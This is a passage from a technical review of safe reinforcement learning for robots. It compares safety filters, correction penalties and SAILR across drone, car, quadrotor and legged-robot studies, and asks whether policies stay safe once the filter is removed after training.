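| All three changes, α = 0.1 | 0.23 ± 0.02 | 11.9 ± 10.9 |
| All three changes, α = 1 | 0.22 ± 0.03 | 6.3 ± 7.5 |
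| All three changes, α = 10 | 0.22 ± 0.02 | 2.7 ± 3.0 |
| All three changes, α = 100 | 0.22 ± 0.02 | not tested |

In the first simulation, agents with the filter violated a constraint about once in 450 steps, roughly 300 times less often than agents with the best fixed penalty. The correction penalty made almost no difference to this rate, even when its weight increased a thousandfold, so the low rate must come from the filter and the safe resets. In separate tests of each change, filtering alone brought violations close to zero, and safe resets reduced them further.

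The filter still allowed some violations because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had softened its constraints. With strict limits, the filter's optimization problem has no solution if the drone is already slightly outside them. Their version could exceed the limits with a penalty, which guaranteed a solution at every step and made training more efficient. The filter is therefore a penalty method at the edge of the permitted region, like the SEMDP's optimizer with a fixed λ. The finished policies had no violations in evaluation when the filter was active.

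The difference was much smaller in the simulation for the real drone. With α = 0.1, the filter's violation rate was barely lower than with the fixed penalty of 1, and both rates varied widely. The filter used a simplified linear model of the drone, while the simulation included the drone's own control software and random noise. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also set the assumed error bound at 0.05, below the largest measured error of 0.13, because they considered the biggest errors outliers. The guarantee therefore did not cover every error. This may be why the correction penalty mattered here, since an agent that proposes fewer unsafe commands depends less on a filter that sometimes fails.

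All of this training took place in simulation. The real drone flew only with finished policies, five times for each of five controllers, so these flights provide no evidence about violations during training on hardware.

Two features of the experiment may have raised the baselines' violation rates of 67% to 83%. First, the position limits were 5% smaller than the figure of eight, so an agent had to leave the permitted region to fly the path perfectly. If the motion along one axis follows a sine wave, perfect tracking breaks that axis's limit about 20% of the time. The task therefore rewards violations, but this probably does not account for most of them. Second, episodes continued after a violation, so a drone that lost control early could add hundreds of unsafe steps to the count.

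The comparison shows that filtering beats fixed penalties, but not that it beats penalties in general. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also tried CPO and the safety layer from Dalal and colleagues, but neither converged on these tasks. They did not report results for an agent with an adjustable Lagrange multiplier.

### Simulating a fallback manoeuvre

Oh and colleagues tested filters against CPO on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the Car robot. In their version of the Goal task, the robot drives past four pillars to a fixed target inside a square wall. In the Circle task, it earns more reward the faster it drives along a circle, again inside a wall. A violation means crossing the wall or, in the Goal task, hitting a pillar. The obstacles stayed in the same places in every episode, whereas the box-pushing experiments shuffled the layout each time.

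Both of their filters use replacement with a fallback policy, which they had trained beforehand. They differ in how they decide when to intervene:

- The **rollout-based filter** simulates the proposed action, followed by the fallback policy for up to 100 steps. If the robot comes almost to a standstill without a violation, the filter accepts the action.
- The **value-based filter** skips the simulation. It uses a neural network that estimates how safe a state is, and intervenes if the estimate falls below a threshold.

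The rollout-based filter tests only one way of reaching safety, so it does not need to search over command sequences, but it may reject an action that a different manoeuvre would have made safe. If it accepts an action and its simulation is accurate, the car has a tested way to stop. This guarantees safety when the obstacles are stationary, because a stopped car among them stays safe.

With the rollout-based filter, the robot had no violations during training on either task across five random seeds. The value-based filter allowed some, which Oh and colleagues attribute to errors in the network's estimates, but still fewer than either method without a filter. CPO had the most violations on the Goal task, and plain SAC had the most on the Circle task. SAC received no cost signal, but each violation ended the episode, so it could not earn any further reward in that episode.

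The two filters share the same fallback policy, so comparing them helps show how much the method of checking safety matters. The rollout filter, which tests manoeuvres in simulation, prevented all violations, while the filter that uses a learned estimate of safety prevented only some. However, the robot also trained in a simulator, so the rollout filter's forecasts were probably close to exact. A filter on a physical robot would have to predict friction, wheel slip and sensor errors.

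The value-based filter may look slightly better than it should, because Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds and chose the one with the highest return and fewest violations, so they selected it partly on the outcomes they reported. CPO may look worse than it should, since its networks had 64 units per layer instead of 256. It also learns slowly, and the main comparison stops after 100,000 steps on the Goal task and 150,000 on the Circle task, far short of Ray and colleagues' ten million. The comparison therefore mostly covers early training, when a filter should help most.

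### How often do filters intervene?

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking directly on the tasks of balancing a pendulum and holding a quadrotor steady in a vertical plane. They tested each method with five learning algorithms, counting discrete and continuous PPO separately, and ran each combination with ten random seeds. They computed the recoverable safe set in advance and used the same one for all the methods.

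Every filtered agent trained without a violation. On the quadrotor task, the unfiltered agents violated the constraints during training. Krasowski and colleagues report that they had some violations even after converging. The unfiltered agents had no safety penalty, so the experiment compares filters with ordinary reinforcement learning and provides no evidence about penalties.

The absence of violations was also expected from the mathematics, because the simulated disturbances came from a known range and the safe set allowed for every disturbance in that range. The result confirms that the filters worked as designed, but it does not show what happens when the model is wrong.

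Krasowski and colleagues plot violation rates during training as curves and give exact figures only for the finished policies. On the quadrotor task, the unfiltered policies from continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC had violation rates of 94% to 96%, while discrete PPO had no violations. The three unsafe policies also earned much less reward than the filtered ones, so they had evidently failed to learn the task. TD3's failure is surprising because it had converged faster than the other unfiltered algorithms during training.

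The methods differ more clearly in their intervention rates. Each entry below gives the share of steps on the quadrotor task in which the filter changed the finished policy's action, first for agents trained without a correction penalty and then for those trained with one.

| Algorithm | Random replacement | Fallback replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | 23% / 10% | 27% / 8% | 47% / 44% |
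| PPO, discrete | 2% / 0% | 41% / 1% | 46% / 2% |
| TD3 | 12% / 13% | 5% / 5% | 26% / 26% |
| SAC | 5% / 5% | 17% / 4% | 52% / 49% |

Projection intervened most often with every algorithm in the table. This fits its tendency to leave the system at the edge of the safe set, where the agent's next proposed action is more likely to be unsafe. Replacement also changed fewer actions than projection during training, and the correction penalty led to the lowest intervention rates.

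Policies with a violation rate of zero can therefore differ greatly in how much they rely on the filter. SAC with projection had no violations, but the filter overrode about half of its actions. This matters little if the filter is perfect and always active. But if each intervention has a small chance of error, a policy that triggers the filter in half of all steps is exposed to that chance about ten times as often as one that triggers it in 5%.

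### A drifting car that failed behind its filter

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car to drift around a bend at about 60 km/h. Drifting means sliding the rear wheels on purpose, so the car is always close to losing control. The agent chose the curvature for the car to follow and an estimate of the road's friction. A predictive filter adjusted the curvature, and a separate controller turned the result into steering and drive forces.

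The filter was supposed to keep the car within 1.5 m of the path. But in the early episode that Zhou and colleagues show, the car drifted more than 5 m away and the episode ended, despite large corrections from the filter. Later in training, the agent proposed safer curvatures, the filter intervened less, and the car completed longer runs. The study doesn't report how many violations occurred, so it is unclear how common such failures were.

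The filter's design suggests possible causes. It plans ten steps ahead but does not require the plan to end in a terminal set, so a plan can stay within bounds for all ten steps and still leave the car unable to recover. The filter's model also assumes that speed, sliding angle and rate of turn stay constant during the plan. This is reasonable for a steady drift, but less so when an untrained agent keeps changing its choice of curve.

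The filter also checks only the curvature, which is one of the agent's two outputs. The other, a friction estimate, goes straight to the controller, which uses it to calculate how the car should drift. An exploratory friction value could therefore destabilise the car even if the filter had approved the curvature. Zhou and colleagues do not test which of these causes mattered, but the example shows that a method called a "filter" does not necessarily guarantee safety.

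### Giving the penalty the same information

As with the SEMDP, it is hard to tell whether a filter prevents violations because it blocks actions or because it has better information than a penalty-based agent. Two experiments help separate these effects by using the same safety check both as a filter and as a penalty.

In the quadrotor study, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained some agents with the correction penalty but let the drone execute the original commands. The penalty depended on how large a correction the filter would have made, so these agents were penalized for dangerous commands before any violation occurred. They had fewer violations than agents without the penalty, but only filtering brought the number close to zero. Better feedback therefore helps, but an agent continues to execute unsafe commands until it has learned from that feedback.

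The other experiment is in *Learning When to Act* (2026), where an agent decides how long a control system can wait before its next measurement. Longer waits reduce communication but make it harder to keep the system stable. In one version, a filter overrides any choice that fails a safety check one step ahead. In the other, a choice that fails the same check is only penalized, using an adjustable Lagrange multiplier.

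The filtered agent had no violations on any of the three simpler tasks. The best saved version of the penalised agent had a violation rate of up to 35%, on a quadrotor, and its final version reached 59%. On a pendulum, the final version's rate averaged 43% but varied greatly between runs. The penalised agent also performed worse on the task, with average waits 21% to 52% shorter. These figures appear to describe saved policies, with the filter still active for the filtered agent, and not all the violations during training. Still, they suggest that a well-informed penalty with an adjustable weight can be much less effective than a filter.

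### Why the results cannot be pooled

In all of these studies, the filter relied on knowledge that the designers supplied or that a network learned before the main training. In the studies that compare violations with and without a filter, the filtered agents had fewer. An average reduction across the studies would be misleading, however, because they count different things.

| Study | Unit of counting | After a violation | Compared with |
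|---|---|---|---|
| Dalal and colleagues | Evaluation episodes that end in a violation | Episode ends | No penalty, fixed penalty near boundaries |
| Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues | Training steps in violation | Episode continues | No penalty, fixed penalties |
| Oh and colleagues | Violations during training | Episode ends | CPO, SAC without a cost signal |
| Krasowski and colleagues | Violation rate during training | Not specified | No penalty |
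| Zhou and colleagues | No count | Episode ends if the car is more than 5 m off the path | No filter |

Whether an episode continues after a violation can change the number of violations counted by a factor of more than a hundred. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' first simulation, a drone that leaves the permitted region at the start of a 250-step episode and never returns adds 250 violations. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, a robot that hits a pillar adds one violation because the collision ends the episode.

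The competing methods also differ too much for a combined estimate. CPO and the Lagrangian penalty in *Learning When to Act* adjust how strongly they respond to cost, while the other studies compare filters against fixed penalties or against agents with no penalty. None tested a filter against the more recent multiplier methods, such as the ADRC method of Zhang and colleagues. Agents trained with that method still often exceeded their budgets, so it would probably not match a filter with an accurate model. It might come much closer to a filter with a poor model, since even a fixed penalty nearly matched the weakest filtered agent in the simulation for the real drone.

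## Is the policy still safe if the planner or filter is removed after training?

After training with a planner or filter, a policy can be put into *filtered deployment*, where the same planner or filter keeps checking or carrying out its choices, or *unfiltered deployment*, where it acts alone. A low violation count during training is weak evidence that the policy will be safe in unfiltered deployment, because it measures the policy and the planner or filter together. Several experiments have tested policies both ways, and policies whose training did nothing to discourage unsafe proposals usually did badly alone.

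The SEMDP's near-zero costs after training were measured with the trajectory optimizer in place. Its policy outputs only subgoals, so it cannot control the robot alone. If the follower drove straight towards each subgoal, the robot would probably cross hazards often, because the agent never received a cost for choosing a subgoal behind a hazard.

### Why the agent keeps proposing unsafe actions

In the example of the car and the obstacle, a projection filter changes every proposal from 10° left to 30° right into 10° left, the nearest safe angle. All these proposals have the same result and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the safe one. The agent can therefore learn to propose 5° right, which makes the car hit the obstacle if the filter is removed.

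Exploration can even make unsafe proposals more attractive. Suppose steering 10° left gives the fastest safe line, and random variation shifts each proposal by up to 5° in either direction. If the policy aims for 10° left, about half its proposals land further left, and the car takes a slower line. If it aims straight ahead, the filter changes every proposal to exactly 10° left, so the agent gets more reward by relying on the filter than by steering safely itself.

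Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learn With Imagination*, describe this as a dilemma because an agent that a filter always shields from unsafe situations never gets the experience it needs to learn to avoid them. The usual remedy is some other signal that the agent's proposed action was unsafe, such as a correction penalty.

### Removing the filter from a drone

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested their finished drone policies with and without the filter. The filtered agents had almost no violations in training. The table shows the average return (total reward before penalties) out of a maximum of 250. As before, α is the weight of the correction penalty and β is the fixed penalty for each step in violation.

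| Training method | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |
| No filter, β = 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, β = 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 |
| No filter, β = 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| No filter, β = 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 |

The policy at α = 1 had the highest return with the filter but lost about 85% of it without the filter. A drone that stayed exactly 1 m from its target point throughout would score about 34, so this policy could hardly follow the path. At α = 10, the average return was the same with and without the filter, but the variation grew from ±14 to ±50 when the filter was removed, so some flights were evidently much worse.

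These returns measure only how closely the drone followed its path. Without the filter, every policy in the table violated the constraints, including those trained at α = 10 and α = 100. Larger penalties did lead to fewer violations. A policy can therefore learn to follow the path when the filter is removed and still depend on the filter for safety.

In theory, an optimal policy would never propose an action that the filter corrects, because each correction reduces its reward. But trained policies are only approximately optimal, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues acknowledge that these policies are not guaranteed to always propose safe actions. They advise keeping the filter even after training with a correction penalty.

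### Teaching safety through corrections

A simpler task separates the effect of the filter from that of the penalty more clearly. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained a simulated robot to cross a floor with randomly placed obstacles. Their filter uses a control barrier function h, a number that is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. Here, h is the distance from the robot to the nearest obstacle or wall. The filter allows a velocity v only if

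∇h·v ≥ −kh,

where ∇h points away from the nearest obstacle and k is a constant. The robot may therefore approach an obstacle only at a speed proportional to its distance. At k = 2 per second, a robot 0.5 m away may approach at no more than 1 m/s.

The agent also received a weighted version of the following term as part of its reward:

min(∇h·v + kh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/w²) − 1.

Here v is the velocity the agent proposed, v_safe is the velocity after filtering, and w sets the scale. The first part is negative when the proposed velocity exceeds the speed limit, and becomes more negative as the excess grows. The second part falls from 0 towards −1 as the filter's correction grows. Both parts are zero when the proposal is safe.

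Yang, Werner and colleagues trained agents with the filter, the penalty, both or neither, and tested them in 1,000 random layouts. All the agents lost some reward for actual collisions. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal.

| Training method | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
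| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Once the filter was removed, the agent trained with only the filter did worse than the agent trained with neither filter nor penalty, which had at least learned from its collisions. The penalty accounts for nearly all of the remaining safety, since the difference between 92.7% with both and 91.9% with the penalty alone could easily be chance. Combining the two mainly helped during training, when the filter prevented violations that the penalty alone did not. The combination may also make policies somewhat more robust, since the gap widened to 91.7% against 87.6% when random disturbances affected the robot's movement in training.

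Even so, the best unfiltered policy failed in about one in fourteen runs. That rate might be acceptable if failure means a robot bumps into furniture, but it would not satisfy a hard constraint.

Sun and colleagues penalise predicted danger rather than the size of the correction. Their filter uses a safety index φ, which rises as the robot gets closer to an obstacle or approaches it faster. A simulator predicts the index after the agent's proposal and after the filter's correction. The *imaginary cost* is the difference:

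imaginary cost = φ(state after proposal) − φ(state after correction).

The agent learns how much more dangerous its own action would have been without executing it. This can be more informative than the size of the correction, because the same change in steering matters more at high speed than at low speed. The learning algorithm also treats the imaginary cost as a constraint, so the agent cannot simply trade it for reward. The constraint is that the largest imaginary cost in each episode should average zero or less across episodes.

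Sun and colleagues prove that if a robot starts in a safe state and never triggers the filter, it follows the same safe path without the filter. The proof assumes a deterministic environment, and it covers a policy only if none of the policy's possible runs triggers the filter. Training controls an average across runs, so the proof does not fully cover the policies that training produces.

In simulated navigation tasks, Sun and colleagues' agents had no violations during training. After every 30,000 training steps, they tested the current policy for 10,000 steps without the filter. The average cost per episode came close to zero, and the cost rate was well below those of CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, even though all the constrained methods had a cost budget of zero. On a task with four hazards, training with the imaginary cost also produced safer unfiltered policies than training with a cost based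 on the size of the correction. However, the filter had a perfect model of the robot during training, which the penalty-based methods did not have.

### SAILR: treating an intervention as the end of the episode

After a correction, the agent in most of these methods carries on and can still earn reward. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, remove this opportunity. Their method, SAILR, teaches the agent that its episode ended at the moment the filter intervened. It works as follows:

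1. In state s, the policy proposes an action a.
2. The filter estimates Q(s, a), the risk of eventual failure if the robot takes action a and then follows a fallback policy μ.
3. The filter compares this with Q(s, μ), the risk if the fallback policy takes over immediately.
4. If Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ) is greater than a threshold η, the fallback policy takes over. Otherwise, the robot executes a.
5. After an intervention, the learning algorithm records that action a led to a final state with a penalty and no further reward.

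Failure means entering an unsafe state, from which the robot cannot return. The risks are probabilities of failure, discounted by a factor γ so that later failures count for less.

Suppose η is 0.01. If the fallback policy has a 2% risk of failure and the proposed action has a 5% risk, the filter intervenes. If the fallback policy has a 40% risk, the filter allows an action with a 40.5% risk. A fixed limit of 3% would block both actions, even though using the fallback policy in the second case would lower the risk by only 0.5 percentage points.

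The intervention and the penalty turn the constrained problem into an unconstrained one, so the agent can use any ordinary learning algorithm. Proposing an unsafe action also has a harsher consequence than a typical correction penalty, because the agent loses all the reward it could have received afterwards.

### What SAILR guarantees without the filter

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the penalty is −1, and the trained policy π is within ε of the best possible total reward in the modified problem. Wagener and colleagues prove two bounds for this policy when it acts alone. The first limits its risk of failure:

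risk(π) ≤ Q(μ) + min(σ + η, 2γ)/(1 − γ) + ε.

Q(μ) is the estimated risk of the fallback policy from the start of an episode, and σ limits how far the estimates can understate risk from one step to the next. The policy's risk when used alone is at most the fallback policy's risk plus allowances for the threshold, errors in the risk estimates and imperfect learning.

The second bound limits how much reward the policy gives up compared with any other policy π*, such as the best safe one:

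V(π*) − V(π) ≤ 2P(π*)/(1 − γ) + ε.

V is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, and P(π*) is the probability that π* would trigger an intervention. The trained policy therefore earns nearly as much as π*, unless the filter would often have stopped π*.

The safety bound is only informative if the threshold η and the learning error ε are tiny. At γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the threshold by 100, so η = 0.001 adds ten percentage points to the permitted risk. Some of the experiments used thresholds of 0.08 and 0.2, which push the bound above 1, so it rules out nothing. The total reward can be as high as 100, so a policy that falls short of this maximum by 1% has ε = 1. The bounds explain why the method should work, but evidence that a particular trained policy is safe has to come from testing it.

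### Every state needs an action that triggers no intervention

The safety bound requires that, in every state where the filter might intervene, the agent has at least one action that triggers no intervention. When this holds, a policy that triggers the filter can always improve by choosing such an action instead, because doing so avoids the penalty and later rewards cannot be negative. The best policy therefore never triggers the filter, however small the penalty.

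If the condition fails, earlier rewards can make it worthwhile for the agent to enter a state where it cannot avoid the penalty. Wagener and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two moves. One earns a reward of 1 but leads to a dead end where every action triggers an intervention, while the other is safe but earns nothing. With γ = 0.9 and a penalty of −1, the first move is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the agent takes it. Without the filter, it then enters the unsafe state every time.

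A penalty of −2 solves this example, since the first move is then worth 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. But if the dead end comes ten steps later, discounting shrinks the penalty to 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.7, and the move's value is positive again, at about 0.3. No fixed penalty works for every problem, and very large penalties make learning unstable.

SAILR's comparison with the fallback policy meets the condition automatically if the threshold is zero or higher. The least risky action in a state is never riskier than the fallback policy, so the filter always permits it. This assumes the agent can take the same actions as the fallback policy. If the fallback is an external emergency stop, the agent may have no equivalent action, so the designers have to check the condition separately.

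### Safe in training, unsafe alone

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. One, a point robot, was rewarded for driving quickly around a circle that lay partly outside the permitted region. Its fallback policy was to brake to a stop. The other, a two-legged running robot called a *half-cheetah*, was rewarded for forward speed and had to keep one part of its body between two heights. They used ten random seeds for the point robot and eight for the half-cheetah.

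With the filter removed after training, SAILR's policies on the point robot were safer and earned more reward than those trained with CPO or a primal-dual method (PPO with an adjustable Lagrange multiplier). This held whether SAILR estimated risk with a neural network, a simulation with the correct mass or a simulation with half the true mass. During training, SAILR also had orders of magnitude fewer violations than either method on both robots.

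The half-cheetah experiment compared two intervention rules. One was a simple heuristic that predicted the height one step ahead and intervened if it would be outside a slightly narrowed range. The other used a planner that searched over the next 16 steps for a way to stay within the limits.

Agents trained with the heuristic had no violations during training, fewer than those trained with the planner, but their finished policies were consistently unsafe once the heuristic was removed. Policies trained with the planner were consistently safe without it, even when the planner's model had the wrong mass.

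Wagener and colleagues think the heuristic probably left some states in which every action triggers an intervention. This is plausible because a one-step check can intervene too late for any action to help. Tests with different penalties support this explanation. The planning rule produced safe policies with any penalty above zero, while the heuristic needed a relatively large one. For both rules, larger penalties made the policies safer but reduced their reward.

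The main results also relied on a safety margin: SAILR's risk estimate rose when the agent came close to a limit, as well as when it crossed one. When Wagener and colleagues removed this margin on the point robot, only the version with an exact simulation still trained safely and achieved a high return afterwards. When the simulation had the wrong mass and there was no margin, violations accumulated during training and the finished policies were less safe.

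### The case for keeping the filter

Oh and colleagues recommend training a policy with a filter and keeping that filter in deployment. Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, which blocks every unsafe action and changes no safe one. If a policy is optimal behind such a filter, its filtered actions are as good as those of the best safe policy. The theorem does not cover the policy's unfiltered actions, which could be unsafe in every state where the filter corrects them. Designers can also build the filter once and train many policies behind it, as long as the robot's dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same.

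*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang et al., September 2026) gives a further reason to keep the policy and filter together. Two simulated four-legged robots competed to cross each other's touchdown line, and a robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Wu and colleagues first trained a filter against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained policies with the filter in place and no penalty for its corrections. For comparison, they trained other policies without the filter and added it only at deployment.

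| Training method | Win rate without / with filter | Safe episodes without / with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behind the filter | not reported / 76.5% | not reported / 90.0% |
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% / 51.3% | 84.2% / 87.6% |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8% / 53.5% | 75.9% / 89.2% |
| CPO | 37.6% / 40.5% | 65.3% / 84.3% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 37.2% / 44.6% | 69.1% / 91.5% |

Adding the filter after training made every penalty-trained policy safer, and PPO-Lagrangian became about as safe as the policy trained behind the filter, but none won much more often. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing actions that the filter had to override, because they had never learned to work with it. In a second game with an attacker and a defender, adding the filter cut one method's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0%. Either removing or adding a filter after training can therefore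 hurt a policy.

Even with the filter kept at deployment, the policy trained behind it had a violation in 10% of episodes, because the filter was a learned approximation and opponents could be reckless.

### The case for training the policy to act alone

The planner may be unavailable when the robot is in use. For example, Wagener and colleagues note that planning may need too much computation outside training. Their half-cheetah runs with the planner took 24 hours each on 64-core servers. The SEMDP's optimizer takes about three quarters of a second per plan, which would also be too slow for a robot that has to react quickly. Sun and colleagues add that an accurate simulator of the robot's surroundings may be too resource-intensive to consult in use.

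Yang, Werner and colleagues make a similar argument for humanoid robots, which have limited onboard computing power and noisy estimates of their own position. A filter using a wrong position estimate can intervene wrongly or fail to intervene. They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation with the filter and penalty, then ran it on hardware without the filter. It avoided obstacles even when its operator's commands would have driven it into them, and it climbed stairs 0.3 m high, which a policy trained without the filter or penalty could not do. These demonstrations show that the approach can work on a complex robot, but they do not provide a failure rate.

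Speed is a weaker reason to remove filters that replace planning with neural networks. Wu and colleagues ran both the policy and the filter 50 times per second on a real robot's onboard computer. Against a human opponent, the robot avoided violations in eight of ten trials as attacker and nine of ten as defender. However, such a filter lacks the guarantee that an exact planner could provide.

A designer can also prepare for both cases by training with a correction penalty and keeping the filter wherever possible. In the drone experiment, raising α from 1 to 10 lowered the filtered return by less than 2% but raised the average unfiltered return from 31.2 to 210.7. If the filter failed in flight, a drone trained with the higher α would probably stay on course but might still break its limits.

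### What penalty-trained policies offer

A policy trained only with penalties never had a planner or filter, so there is nothing to remove after training. The drone policies trained without a filter earned more reward when run without one than with one, but all of them still violated the constraints.

How safely a policy trained with penalties acts without a filter depends heavily on the information in those penalties. A policy trained with only the barrier-function penalty did almost as well without the filter as one trained with both. CPO and the Lagrangian methods, which learn from costs after violations, did worse than SAILR on the point robot and worse than the imaginary cost in navigation. For training in a simulator, an informative penalty may therefore be enough to prepare a policy for unfiltered use, though a filter is much more valuable for training on a physical robot.

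## Does restricting the actions slow learning or lower the final reward?

An agent that cannot enter part of its environment cannot find out what is there, so it will miss the best policy if that policy passes through the restricted area. Even if it doesn't, the agent has fewer ways to experiment and may learn more slowly. Oh and colleagues describe this as the common view of safety filters. They also mention a complaint from control engineers that a policy that doesn't account for its filter can keep proposing actions that the filter overrides, making the robot jerk back and forth, which is known as *chattering*.

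### What a perfect filter preserves

Oh and colleagues prove that a filter need not lower the final reward. Their theorem has four main assumptions:

- Every training episode starts in the largest recoverable safe set, from which the system can stay safe forever.
- The environment's dynamics and rewards stay the same over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- The filter intervenes only when a proposed action could take the system out of that set, and it then substitutes an action that keeps the system inside.
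- The filter itself does not change.

Three conclusions follow:

1. The system stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever policies the learning algorithm produces.
2. An algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of this kind also converges behind the filter.
3. If the learned policy comes within ε of the best possible total reward behind the filter, then policy and filter together come within ε of the best policy that never fails.

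The first conclusion follows from the definition of the filter. The second holds because an environment with a fixed filter is itself an environment with fixed rules, although the algorithm still has to explore it enough.

For the third, compare an agent that can propose anything with one that only ever picks safe actions. Write A for all actions, A_safe(s) for the safe ones in state s, and φ(s, a) for the action the filter executes when the agent proposes a. The best achievable value V of a state satisfies

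- with the filter: V(s) = max over a in A of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[V(next state)] };
- with safe actions only: V(s) = max over a in A_safe(s) of { r(s, a) + γE[V(next state)] }.

The filter executes every safe action the agent proposes and never executes an unsafe one, so as a ranges over A, φ(s, a) takes exactly the values in A_safe(s). The two equations are therefore the same, and because γ is below 1, they have only one solution, so both agents can earn the same reward.

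The theorem describes what the agent eventually learns, but not how long learning takes. It also relies on existing convergence proofs, which cover methods such as Q-learning with a separate table entry for each state and action. Algorithms that use large neural networks generally have no such guarantee.

The experimental results are consistent with the theorem. On the Goal task, agents using either of Oh and colleagues' filters ended with about the same return as SAC without a filter. CPO's return was much lower after the same number of steps but caught up with longer training. On the Circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter had a clearly higher return than all the others, even after CPO had converged. A filter cannot make a better policy available, so SAC without a filter must have missed one it could in principle have found.

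Training with the filter also helps reduce chattering. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested policies on their real drone with the filter on, where the maximum possible return was 375. The policy trained without a filter or penalty scored 263.5, while the best policy trained with the filter scored 316.1 and changed its commands less abruptly. A policy trained with a fixed penalty of 1 scored 311.7 and flew more smoothly than both. Training with a filter or a penalty helped, but on this task it mattered little which one was used.

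### What an over-cautious filter costs

A perfect filter is hard to build because, according to Oh and colleagues, the exact method for computing the largest safe set does not scale beyond six continuous state dimensions. Their robot observed 40 quantities in one task and 72 in the other. Designers therefore use approximations, and one that must never accept an unsafe action will reject some safe ones.

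Suppose two hazards with a radius of 0.3 m have their centres 0.9 m apart. A robot that drives midway between them stays 0.45 m from each centre and incurs no cost. A planner that strictly keeps its waypoints at least 0.5 m from every centre, the margin in the SEMDP, cannot send the robot through this gap. If the route through the gap takes 4 seconds, the route around the hazards takes 7, and the reward is 10 minus the number of seconds, the agent earns at most 3 per episode instead of 6.

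This loss of 3 units of reward per episode does not shrink with training, because no subgoal the agent could choose produces the missing path. A penalty-based agent would probably hit the hazards while learning to use the gap, but it could then earn 6 in every episode. Lowering the margin to 0.45 m opens the gap but leaves less room for sensor and steering errors. Yang and colleagues saw this trade-off when they varied the margin.

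In SAILR's performance bound, the same loss depends on how often the best policy would trigger the filter. If it never would, the filter's caution causes no loss. This may be why the rollout-based filter did so well. It tests only one fallback manoeuvre, so it wrongly rejects some actions and is not perfect in the theorem's sense, but those actions were evidently not needed for a high return on those two tasks.

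### Reward that requires violations

The theorem compares the filtered agent with the best policy under hard constraints. A policy with a positive cost budget can get a higher reward because it is allowed some violations. In the shortcut example, a budget of 1 raised the best average reward from 6 to 7, which no filter that prevents every violation can reach.

Experiments show the same effect. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' drone received the highest reward when it trained and flew without a filter, but it left the permitted region to do so. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared SAC without constraints with a method that restricts the agent's actions. In two simulated tasks, SAC's final policies performed better but still violated the constraints. In one task, a drone follows a moving target, and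 in the other, the agent controls the accelerations of an air hockey robot.

This extra reward is irrelevant if violations are unacceptable. Safety can also reduce reward less than it first appears. On MassPush1, the SEMDP earned far less reward than the version with a learned goal-reacher, which often violated the constraint. But giving the planner the true obstacle positions closed more than half of that gap without any violations, so a better sensor could recover much of the lost reward without relaxing the rule.

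### Action aliasing

Even a perfect filter can make learning harder. In the steering example, a projection filter turned many unsafe proposals into the same safe angle, 10° left. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

Suppose the best angle is 20° left and the policy currently proposes 5° right, with random variation of up to 5° either way. All its proposals lie between straight ahead and 10° right, so the car always steers 10° left. The agent never observes that steering further left would be better. With several action dimensions, the agent loses only part of this information. It can still learn which way to move along the boundary of the safe set, but not that it should move towards and across that boundary.

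The effect on learning depends on where the designers put the filter. One option is to treat it as part of the environment. Many algorithms train a critic to predict the total reward after each possible action, then shift the policy in the direction that raises the prediction. Across aliased actions the correct prediction is constant, so a perfect critic gives the policy no direction. A real critic is a neural network with approximation errors, which can create a slope that happens to be useful.

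The other option is to make the filter the last layer of the policy and differentiate through it. The critic then evaluates only safe actions, which avoids the flat region. But the policy update now contains the factor

∂(executed action)/∂(proposed action),

which is zero for the steering example, because a small change in an unsafe proposal does not change the executed angle. This happens however good or bad the critic is. At a corner of the safe set, where several limits meet, even more directions disappear.

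Markgraf and colleagues prove that both designs have the same best achievable value. They also test the designs on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point among obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table shows average returns for TD3, an algorithm whose policy outputs a single action for each state. Values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Filter in environment | Same, with correction penalty | Filter in policy | Same, with best remedy |
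|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Differentiating through the filter without a remedy was clearly worse than the other design on three of the four tasks, partly because several training runs failed to converge. With a remedy, it matched or beat the other design on all four. The results with remedies are somewhat inflated because they show the best of several settings, and returns varied widely between runs.

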